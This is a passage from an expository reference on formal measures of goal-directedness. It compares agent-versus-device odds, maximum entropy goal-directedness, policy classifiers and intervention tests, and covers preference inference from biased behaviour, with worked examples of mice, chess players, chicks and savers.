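The part in brackets is the evidence for a goal, and with equal starting weights it equals the logarithm of the odds. Every agent miss counts against the goal, whatever its cause. Some misses are unavoidable even for the perfect trip, because the observer has to learn which of four balloons the triangle is heading for and how reliable it is, and cannot know which of two equally short routes it will take. These misses make up the 11.3 nats.

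Agent models can also predict badly because their list of goals is incomplete. In another test, the triangle set off for one balloon, changed course before reaching it, and went to the green one instead. No single balloon explains this path. The device models missed by 64.5 nats and agent models with one fixed goal by 92.1, so an observer would confidently call the triangle a device. Orseau and colleagues then let the goal switch along the way, with a probability of 1/(t+1) at step t, which makes switches rare. Allowing for a change of goal reduced the agent models' miss by about 62 nats, to 30.3, and the odds became hundreds of trillions to one in favour of an agent.

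Switching goals must carry a penalty. If an observer could change the goal at every step without one, any path would look purposeful, because every move leads towards something. In this model, the penalty for a switch at step 20 is about 3 nats, plus a little more for specifying the new goal. If a system changes goals once, better predictions can easily outweigh that penalty, but a system that seems to change goals every few steps will probably look like a device.

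The evidence also depends on the quality of the device models. *Agents and Devices* considers an ideal observer whose device models include every program a computer can run, with a weight of 2^−ℓ for a program of ℓ bits. Device models were meant to be a baseline without goals, but some of these programs are planners, which take a goal and compute the best actions. A device model that contains a planner can predict whatever an agent model can, and its program is longer by at most the length of the planner. The evidence for a goal therefore has a fixed limit, however long the record gets.

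The paper's remedy is to penalise programs for running time as well as length, since planning is slow. But the agent models are not penalised for the time they spend planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. This correction is ad hoc, and a different one would give different odds. In practice, a stated and fairly simple baseline seems better than an ideal one.

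If a baseline has already learned a system's habits, assuming a goal improves the predictions very little. For example, a program that has memorised a delivery robot's routes will predict them on ordinary days as well as any model that assumes the robot has a goal. Most of the evidence for a goal will come from days when roadworks force the robot off its usual routes and the customer's address still predicts where it ends up.

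### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare predictions based on a goal with chance, without using device models. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones directly affect which. An investigator chooses which variables are the system's decisions and writes down a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number. MEG is how much better than chance the decisions can be predicted by treating them as attempts to increase U.

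Real agents are rarely perfect, so the model has to predict how an imperfect one would behave. For each level of success that the system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. This assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. For a single decision d in situation s, the result is

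π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the average utility that follows from choosing d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. They call this a soft-optimal policy, with rationality parameter β. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best option almost every time. If β is negative, it favours bad options. When there are several decisions in a row, the average utility also has to take later moves into account, and the model assumes that these will be imperfect in the same way.

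If each decision has n options, the score of a policy π is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(d | s) − ln (1/n) ) ],

where the sum covers all the decisions and the average is over what the system actually does. The best β is the one at which the model earns the same average utility as the system, so a computer can find it by raising β whenever the system outperforms the model and lowering it whenever the model does better.

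Their main example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal chance. The mouse can see where the cheese is and heads towards it 80% of the time. Say that getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. With β = ln 2, the formula gives the right move a probability of 2/(2 + ½), which is 80%. The average log-probability of what the mouse does is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50,

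compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a blind guess. The mouse therefore scores 0.19 nats, and a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. Going the wrong way one time in five costs nearly three-quarters of the score. In terms of residuals, a guesser who knows nothing misses by 0.69 nats per choice, of which the goal explains 0.19 and leaves 0.50 unexplained.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three desirable properties. First, rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score, because such changes don't alter what the agent prefers. By contrast, a simpler measure that fixed β at 1 instead of fitting it would make the perfect mouse look more goal-directed when the researcher gave the cheese 2 points and its absence −2. Second, the score is zero for a system that acts at random and highest for one that always takes the only optimal action. The maximum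 is the sum of ln n over all the decisions, so larger problems allow higher scores. Third, the score is zero for any outcome that the system's decisions can't affect.

Multiplying the utility by −1 counts as rescaling under the first property, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. The researchers argue that this behaviour is no more likely to be an accident than heading for the cheese. Giving the score a minus sign when a system does worse than chance would distinguish the two mice.

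If a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system is provably at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. For example, if a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, its score for tomorrow's outcome must be at least as high as its score for next week's. An investigator can therefore detect long-term goals without waiting to see how they turn out. However, a high score for tomorrow's outcome doesn't show whether the system wants that outcome for its own sake.

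### MEG on the edge of a cliff

One test of MEG used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal square, loses 10 for landing on a cliff square, and loses 1 for landing on any other square.

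One experiment tested policies that follow the best route except for a fraction ε of random moves. When the utility function was CliffWorld's own points system, MEG was 2.4 nats with ε at 0.1, 0.20 at 0.5, and close to zero at 0.9. In the other experiment, a fully optimal policy with a single goal square scored 37.8, so a few random moves seem to remove more than nine-tenths of the score.

The likely reason is that the soft-optimal model makes serious mistakes much less probable than minor ones, whereas an agent that slips at random will step off the cliff as readily as it takes a harmless detour. Allowing for those falls requires a β so low that the model also predicts the good moves badly. The agent models in *Agents and Devices* treat all mistakes alike and should handle this sort of agent better. How much of the behaviour counts against a goal therefore depends on what mistakes one expects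 from an agent with that goal.

An investigator often won't know the goal, so the researchers also used a neural network to search for the utility function over the grid's squares that best explains the behaviour. With ε at 0.1, the function it found predicted the policy far better than the points system that had produced the policy, scoring 26.1 nats rather than 2.4. A search for the best-fitting goal can therefore detect goal-directed behaviour but misidentify the goal.

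The other experiment widened the goal region from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time. For the true points system, the score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. A larger target is easier to hit, so hitting it is weaker evidence of aim. When the network searched for the goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the true one. (With one goal square, the search found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true function, because it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.)

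### What the score depends on

MacDermott and colleagues list several limits of MEG. Computing it requires running different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. The calculation may also need too much computing power in large environments.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of variables. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because its goal can always be described as doing exactly what it did. The researchers conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. If the investigator leaves out the variable that the system's goal actually concerns, the score may be misleadingly low. Splitting an outcome into finer categories can also change the score.

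The time of day carried 0.28 bits of information about which way the delivery robot turned at the junction. The mouse's 0.19 nats also equal 0.28 bits, because both follow the same 80–20 pattern. An investigator who wrote down a utility function that rewarded turning left in the morning and right in the afternoon would find the robot exactly as goal-directed as the mouse. The two cases differ only in the judgement that cheese is a sensible thing to want and a left turn before noon is not.

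This freedom is greater if the investigator can also choose what the system believes. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every system has at least one description as a perfectly rational agent with some goal and some beliefs about its surroundings. The description may be trivial. For example, a coin-tossing machine acts optimally for any goal that is equally likely to be achieved whatever the machine does. For deterministic systems, and only for those, there is always a combination of goal and beliefs that makes the actual behaviour the only optimal one. A music box, for instance, can be described as an agent that believes playing its tune is the only way to achieve its goal.

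A perfect fit is therefore evidence of a goal only if the candidate goals are restricted. MEG lets investigators restrict them by defining utility over outcomes, such as squares on a grid, and not over the system's actions. Another approach is to accept a goal only if its description is shorter than a description of the system, so that the goal can't just be a copy of the behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces the comparison of predictions with a check on whether a system's internal workings are consistent with holding beliefs about hidden facts and acting on them optimally.

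*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, presents further objections to MEG. In one of their examples, a mouse is so near a black hole that it will fall in no matter which way it runs. Running at random would get it there as surely as anything else, so its behaviour can't show whether it wants to reach the black hole. MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, which seems right for a measure of evidence.

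The example with two mice is harder to answer. Both mice can smell the cheese and compete for it. If one sees the other moving away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The best move for each depends on the other's strategy, so there is no fixed environment in which to compute a soft-optimal policy. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An investigator could treat the rival's current behaviour as part of the environment, but the score would then change whenever the rival's behaviour did. Much the same problem arises for AI systems that interact with people or with each other.

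Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG mixes up having a goal with being able to reach it. A mouse that badly wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell might find it 80% of the time, and so might a less motivated mouse with a good sense of smell. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its measured abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that agents moving on grids made optimal moves less often when the grid was larger, there were more obstacles or the goal was further away. These errors have a clear structure, but limited ability on harder tasks explains it at least as well as a lack of interest in the goal does.

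### A classifier for goal-directed policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a score that is easier to compute. They start from different ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy completely at random. Another is to pick a random reward function and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They define goal-directedness as a ratio:

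G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

Like the odds in *Agents and Devices*, this measure compares how well two explanations predict the same behaviour, but it doesn't specify a particular goal. A policy scores highly if it is optimal for many different reward functions. A stricter version uses sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places, because an agent has to plan ahead to reach those rewards.

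Computing these probabilities directly is impractical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a probability c that a policy came from a reward function, G = c/(1 − c). For example, a policy with c = 0.8 scores 4.

The test used 10,000 small artificial environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. The most informative feature was whether a policy ever stays in the same state forever, followed by how many other states it can reach. Policies with high scores tended to keep moving and to keep many states within reach. A small neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. These features may not indicate purpose, because an agent that wandered aimlessly without stopping would also have them.

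The researchers then applied the idea to Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies on maths problems using the error on every token (word or word fragment), and others using the error on only one or ten random tokens per answer. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activations could tell them apart. On models trained with a different set of maths problems, it still ranked the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, then the ten-token models, then those trained on every token.

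This shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but falls far short of showing that the sparsely trained models are more goal-directed. An agent rewarded at the end of a maze has to plan the steps that lead there, but a model scored on one random token of a solution doesn't obviously have to plan. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related worry, that different systems may pursue the same goal through quite different internal states. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks and found that a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This doesn't refute Xu and Rivera's result, though, because their classifier used activations instead of weights.

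### Changing what actions lead to

All of these scores depend on what a system does under given conditions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that this can make an accidental effect look purposeful. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Nothing could reduce the flow of water better, so a measure based only on behaviour might count the rock as an agent, even though it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They also point out that the compression idea behind *Agents and Devices* doesn't work for very simple behaviour, since no goal can shorten the description of a single yes-or-no choice.

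Another proposal defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The test case is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can run left or right, but 25% of the time it slides the opposite way. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. Running right therefore gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and running left gives it a 30% chance.

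Suppose the mouse always runs right. A clockwork mouse with its wheels set to run right would do the same, and no measure based on this record could tell them apart. The investigator then changes the setup and gives the mouse repeated trials to learn. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese starts running left. If the cheese stays where it was but the ice is made so slippery that the mouse usually slides opposite to the way it runs, it also learns to run left, because that makes it slide right. The clockwork mouse runs right in every case. A baseline predictor trained on the original record would start to mispredict the real mouse's moves after either change, and the mouse's pursuit of the cheese would explain the errors.

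The same method can distinguish what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The investigator changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. MEG's result about tomorrow and next week does not settle whether a goal is wanted for its own sake or as a means.

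Under this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if the heater had been changed to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Most programs trained by reinforcement learning are classified the same way, because their policy no longer changes after training. Kenton and colleagues accept these surprising results and argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

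MacDermott and colleagues criticise the method for giving only a yes-or-no answer and for being theoretical rather than readily applicable. They also show that the answer can depend on how the investigator draws the causal model. The method requires labels for the variables that set the rules of the situation, such as how slippery the ice is. When the researchers drew essentially the same mouse example with and without such labels, the method identified an agent in only one of the drawings.

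But interventions address an acknowledged weakness of MEG, which is that it scores behaviour only in the situations the system meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in a first move that leads them to different parts of the environment. A utility function may also predict well only because it coincides with the real goal in familiar conditions. Shah's worry about AI systems after deployment applies here. In the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the post's author replied that one can require the goal to predict behaviour in new settings too, but that expecting it to do so requires further assumptions about the system's internal workings. Shah agreed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG on data from interventions, which might separate true goals from coincidental ones, but they leave this to future work.

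## Comparing the measures on simple systems

The differences between these measures are easier to see when they are all applied to the same few systems. Suppose that at each step a piece of cheese appears at random on the left or right, and a system that can see it goes left or right. The 80% seeker goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the perfect seeker always does. Three other systems ignore the cheese: a coin flipper, a coin-and-copy machine (which flips a coin on odd steps and repeats the previous move on even ones), and a clock that alternates between left and right from a random start. The table gives average scores in bits per step. The calculation is this reference's own illustration, not a published result.

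| System | Residual given past acts | Residual given past acts and the cheese | Residual that informs later acts | Dependence on own past | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% seeker | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Perfect seeker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin flipper | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-and-copy machine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An ideal predictor that sees only past acts cannot predict the seekers' turns better than chance, because the seekers follow the cheese and the cheese's earlier positions do not help predict its next one. The predictor has one bit of uncertainty per step for both seekers, the same as for the coin flipper. It has half a bit per step for the coin-and-copy machine, and none for the clock after the first move.

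Giving the predictor the cheese's location removes all uncertainty about the perfect seeker. For the 80% seeker, 0.72 bits remain because the location doesn't determine when that seeker will go the wrong way. The other three figures stay the same.

When each system's acts are predicted from its past acts, only the coin-and-copy machine's residuals help to predict later acts, because each coin flip also determines the next turn. The clock has no residuals because its past acts predict its later ones perfectly.

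The measure of dependence on a system's own past is the 2008 autonomy measure, with the cheese's positions and the step number counted as the environment. The clock scores a full bit. Because its starting direction was random, the step number alone doesn't reveal which way it will turn, but its previous turn does. If someone wrote the starting direction on the clock's case and the investigator counted that label as part of the environment, the score would fall to zero.

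The MEG scores for the two seekers are those of the mouse in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, converted from nats to bits. The other three systems score zero because they reach the cheese half the time, which is no better than chance.

An investigator who looked for structure in the acts alone would pick out the coin-and-copy machine and the clock, whose acts are unrelated to the cheese. A list of the perfect seeker's lefts and rights, however long, would look just like the coin flipper's. The investigator can identify the seekers only by comparing their acts with where the cheese is and whether they get it.

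For every system in the table, MEG equals the drop in the residual once the predictor knows where the cheese is, but only because the two sides are equally likely. If the cheese were on the left 90% of the time, the perfect seeker would mostly go left, so its residual given past acts would be only 0.47 bits. Knowing the cheese's position would remove all of it, but the seeker's MEG score would still be 1 bit. A machine that always turns left, even when there is no cheese, would find the cheese 90% of the time and have an MEG score of 0.53 bits, nearly twice the 80% seeker's. Its residual would be zero whether or not the predictor knew where the cheese was, which correctly indicates that the cheese makes no difference to it. MEG would also indicate this if the investigator made both sides equally likely again.

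### Surprising moves and predictable results

An observer who can't see the cheese can't predict which way the perfect seeker will turn, but can be sure that it will get the cheese. The same observer can predict the clock's next turn with certainty, but there is an even chance that the clock will find no cheese there.

In his October 2008 essay *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky argues that this combination of unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes is typical of intelligence. He is a weak chess player and can't tell where Garry Kasparov will move, but he can give each legal move a probability. These probabilities might be well calibrated, so that the moves he rates at 10% come up about one time in ten. He imagines a computer that picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. On every turn, his forecast is the same for the computer as for Kasparov, yet he would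 easily beat the computer and have no chance against Kasparov.

This forecaster's residuals are about the same size for both opponents, but a move he thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, and probably reflects something Yudkowsky missed if Kasparov does. Only Kasparov's surprises tend to lead to a win, which is the sort of structure claim 3 requires. The example depends on the forecaster's limits, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A player who could work out all the consequences of every move would know which unlikely moves were good, and would stop giving the two opponents the same forecast.

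One commenter pointed out that nobody can predict a purely random opponent's moves, but a competent player can be confident that it will lose. Unpredictable moves and a predictable result therefore don't establish that whoever makes the moves has a goal. The result may be predictable because of what the other player wants.

*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) develops Yudkowsky's point into a proof that nobody can accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. The proof uses the same reasoning as Arbital's remark about Deep Blue, and it doesn't rule out predicting some of the decisions. The paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent being predicted.

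Chess provides figures for both halves of Yudkowsky's contrast. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, publishes a table of expected scores in its rating regulations, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player can expect to score 0.5 per game against an opponent with the same rating, 0.64 against one rated 100 points lower, 0.76 if the gap is 200 points, and 0.92 if it is 400. Above 735 points, the expected score rounds to 1. If draws were impossible, a game between equally rated players would be as uncertain as a coin toss, even if both were trying as hard as they could to win. Because the predictability of the result depends on the difference in skill, an unpredictable result is not evidence that the players lack goals.

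Individual moves are harder to predict. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of neural networks trained on human games to predict the moves of players of a given strength. Their accuracy ranged from 46% to just over 52%. Two of the strongest chess engines, Stockfish and Leela, matched human moves at most about 46% of the time. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that the latest version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves. They tested it on 884,049 positions from fast online games, leaving out the first ten moves of each game, which a model could memorise, and everything after a player first had less than 30 seconds left. A typical position has at least 20 legal moves, so a random guess would be right roughly 5% of the time.

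The engines' 46% match rate with human moves is perhaps the most relevant figure here, because an engine searches for strong moves and needs no knowledge of human habits. Assuming that people want to win therefore explains a good deal of their behaviour, and training on human games raises the match rate by several percentage points.

Some of the remaining residual has structure that "wants to win" doesn't obviously explain. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) describes a small network that predicts moves in somewhat slower games. Its first guess is right 55.23% of the time, and the actual move is among its top five guesses 90.95% of the time. Adding the last 20 moves to the current position raised the model's accuracy by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the time limits and the clock raised it by another 2.38. Apart from details such as castling rights and repeated positions, the best move in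 chess doesn't depend on how the players reached the position. If people always played the single best move, knowing the earlier moves would hardly help. Monroe and colleagues also found a substantial gain from the previous seven positions, but no significant further gain from going back 31. They suggest that history helps because players form plans and reveal weaknesses. Only the plans serve the goal of winning, and the gain in accuracy alone can't show how much of it comes from them.

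These networks are not clean baselines either. Maia-3 and Otter both learn to predict the result of the game as well as the next move. Monroe and colleagues also found features inside Maia-3 that correspond to forks and pins, two tactics for winning pieces, so a predictor can learn a great deal about a goal without explicit information that there is one.

Otter's results also suggest that stronger players aren't always harder to predict. Its accuracy is highest, at 57.38%, for players rated 1900 to 1999, the second-strongest of its 11 groups. Perhaps stronger players choose the same good move more often, while weaker players make a wider variety of mistakes.

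### Reversing the controls

The perfect seeker might have no goal, only a reflex to go towards the smell. In the cheese test, the reflex and the goal always predict the same turns, so either one removes the whole residual, and MEG is 1 bit in both cases. Watching the same test for longer would not distinguish them.

The measures disagree if an investigator reverses the controls, so that a step to the left carries the system to the right and vice versa. This is an extreme version of the slippery ice in Kenton and colleagues' mouse example. A system with the reflex keeps stepping towards the smell and misses the cheese every time. A system whose goal is to get the cheese, and which has had time to learn, steps away from the smell and gets it. If both had moved the right way only 80% of the time before the reversal, the one with the reflex would drop to 20%, and the other could get back to 80%.

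As with the ice, a baseline predictor trained on the original test would mispredict only the system that had adapted, and the goal would explain the predictor's errors. MEG can't distinguish the two systems without the minus sign for doing worse than chance. It gives 1 bit both to a reflex that always leads away from the cheese and to a perfect seeker that has learned the new controls.

The system must have a chance to learn about the change before its response is measured. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy from those made afterwards. If the investigator reverses the controls for a single trial without warning, even a mouse that badly wants the cheese will step the wrong way. The reversal has to last for many trials, and the measurement should wait until learning has levelled off, though with people it is usually enough to tell them about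 the reversal.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tried a reversal of this kind on 40 hungry chicks, four days old when training began. Each chick went into a narrow runway with a familiar food cup, and a motor moved the cup whenever the chick moved. For half of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. A chick that walked 10 cm towards the food ended up 10 cm further from it, and could reach the cup only by walking away from it. For the others, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they had further to walk but could still go straight to the food.

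Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food in each trial. In some groups only the cup moved, and in others all of the chick's visible surroundings moved with the cup.

| What moved | Success with normal direction | Success with reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 99% | 35% |
| All visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

In the reversed conditions, the chicks mostly chased the cup away. When Hershberger turned the motor off at the end, every group reached the food in at least 96% of trials.

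Taken at face value, the test suggests that most of the chicks had a reflex and no goal, which is hard to believe of hungry animals. The chicks for which only the cup moved tried different tactics. They first learned to walk to a piece of shiny tape that marked the spot where they could catch the cup. Later they began to turn back too early, and some would wander away, pecking at the wall, and then suddenly lunge at the cup. This worked less well than going all the way to the tape, but it looks more like pursuit of food than a single fixed response.

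Hershberger concluded that a chick can choose what to approach but not the muscle movements that take it there, because these follow automatically from what it sees. If so, the chick has a goal but relies on something like a reflex to reach it. Failing the reversal test is then only weak evidence against a goal, especially in very young animals that have hardly walked anywhere.

Passing the test isn't conclusive either. One chick reached the food in all but 6 of its last 60 trials, even though its entire surroundings moved the wrong way. It faced the wall, sidestepped left until the tape was in front of it, and lowered its head to eat. When it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup away like the other chicks, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. Sidestepping until it saw the tape could be another reflex, which the chick had acquired because it led to food. An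 investigator could test this by moving the tape away from the cup and seeing whether the chick, given enough trials, found a new routine to reach the food.

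## When a regular departure is a mistake and when it is another goal

When Hershberger made the food cup move away from his chicks, they mostly chased it out of reach. We assume they were making a mistake, because we know hungry animals want to eat, but that knowledge doesn't come from the record of what the chicks did. An observer who went only by results might conclude that they wanted to keep food at a distance.

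The same question arises for any structured residual. If the delivery robot takes a longer route along the canal every Friday, it may have a second goal that takes it there, or its map may wrongly show a street as closed on Fridays. A second goal would explain the structure, as claim 3 requires, but an error in the map would explain it too.

### Why behaviour and simplicity don't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent in two parts. A reward R gives every action in every situation a number. A planner p turns that reward into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. Together they produce the policy π:

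p(R) = π.

The observer has to infer the planner p and the reward R from the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help. Even then, any reward fits the behaviour, because the planner could be one that outputs π whatever the reward is.

Suppose a person opens a savings account on payday, intending to save, and spends the money a month later. At least five descriptions fit this behavior.

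| Planner | Reward | Is the spending a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation | Values savings | Yes |
| Always takes the best action | 1 point for opening the account, 1 for spending the money | No |
| Opens the account and spends the money, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | No |
| Always takes the worst action | −1 point for opening the account, −1 for spending the money | Yes |
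| Pursues the opposite of what the person values, and gives in to temptation | Dislikes savings | No |

Most people would choose the first description, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't simpler. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and their argument has three steps.

First, running the planner on the reward produces π in every pair that fits the behaviour, so no such pair can be simpler than π by more than the length of a short instruction to run the planner. Second, the pairs in the three middle rows take little more than π to describe. For example, the tailored reward is "1 point for doing what π does, otherwise 0". These pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be. Third, the last row puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward from the first row. The signs cancel, so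 the behaviour is the same, and adding them hardly changes the complexity.

"About as simple" means within a constant that depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that gives the true pair a very short description. But in any reasonable language, a preference for simplicity can't distinguish someone who values savings from someone who hates them. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help.

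Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the description most people would accept is more complex than the trivial ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, which people disagree about.

The shortest program for everything a person would do might well work by planning for a reward. If so, the planner that "ignores the reward" in the trivial pairs has another planner and reward hidden inside it, much like the device models that contain planners in *Agents and Devices*. All five descriptions make the same predictions and differ only in what the person wants and where the person goes wrong. This difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, some reward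 that fits the person's behaviour makes the outcome at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

### Building in known biases

One reply is that human failings are systematic. Psychologists have studied many of them, and an observer can build them into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away is weighted by, for example, 1/(1 + t). Someone who discounts like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

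*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example about a gym membership, and its numbers can also be applied to the saver. Opening the account is a chore worth −1, going without the money next month is worth −16, and having savings the month after is worth 30. On payday the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats doing nothing. A month later, going without is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so spending the money, which is worth 0, looks better. Three planners with this same reward and discounting can still act differently. A naive planner doesn't foresee the change of mind, so it opens the account and then spends the money. A sophisticated planner foresees it and never opens the account. A resolute planner sticks to the original plan and saves.

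Evans and his co-authors tested their model on a simulated agent choosing where to eat. The agent went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian cafe once, taking a long route to the cafe that avoided passing a doughnut shop. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. With discounting included, the model explained the long route as an attempt to avoid temptation and gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed that the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the support for the model is weak. The test also compares the model with people's opinions, and people may share the model's assumptions.

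Assuming the wrong bias can make the inferred goal less accurate. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

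Even knowing an agent's bias may not be enough to identify its mistakes. In their paper on discounting, Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who knows exactly how an agent discounts, and has unlimited data from one environment, generally still can't tell what the agent would do if it stopped discounting that way. For example, compare the saver with a second naive planner who enjoys opening accounts (1 point), slightly dislikes going without (−1) and doesn't care about savings. For both planners, opening the account on payday is worth 1 point more than doing nothing, and going without a month later is worth 1 point less than spending. They will therefore behave identically, even if their choices are noisy. But without discounting, the saver would gain 14 points by going without and the second planner would lose 1, so spending is a mistake only for the saver.

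Better models of planning improve predictions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard methods assume that people plan to the end of the task. When the researchers let the planning distance vary with the situation, accuracy in predicting people's actions rose from 55% to 65% on the road and from 63% to 72% on the highway. The inferred rewards changed much less. The two methods' rewards agreed nearly as well as those from repeated runs of the same method.

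This fits the view that many of the departures came from limited foresight, but the researchers built that view into the model by giving all planning distances the same reward. Plain imitation, which infers no reward, predicted best, with 69% and 79%. The researchers also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers, a sensible check because that evidence comes from outside the task, but the results were mixed. More impulsive drivers looked further ahead when close to another car, while more impulsive pedestrians tended, if anything, to do the opposite.

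### Habits and hidden reasons

Many models treat departures as random and use MEG's exponential formula for the probability of each action. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula differently. Economists assume that people always choose what is best for them but that the observer can't see some of their reasons, whereas machine-learning researchers assume that the agent randomises. Both assumptions give the same choice probabilities, so even an unstructured residual could be due entirely to good reasons that nobody recorded.

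Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, deal with departures that repeat. A person walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. A model with random errors still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as a fresh draw. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential formula to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

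where J(π) is the average total reward that a policy earns. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but each person has one policy and keeps to it.

Suppose that both models initially give route A a 10% chance, and that people always take the same route. The first trip by route A carries 3.3 bits of surprise under each model. Every later trip carries another 3.3 bits under the random-error model and none under the policy model. The random-error model's residual therefore has a lot of structure, and a habit explains all of it.

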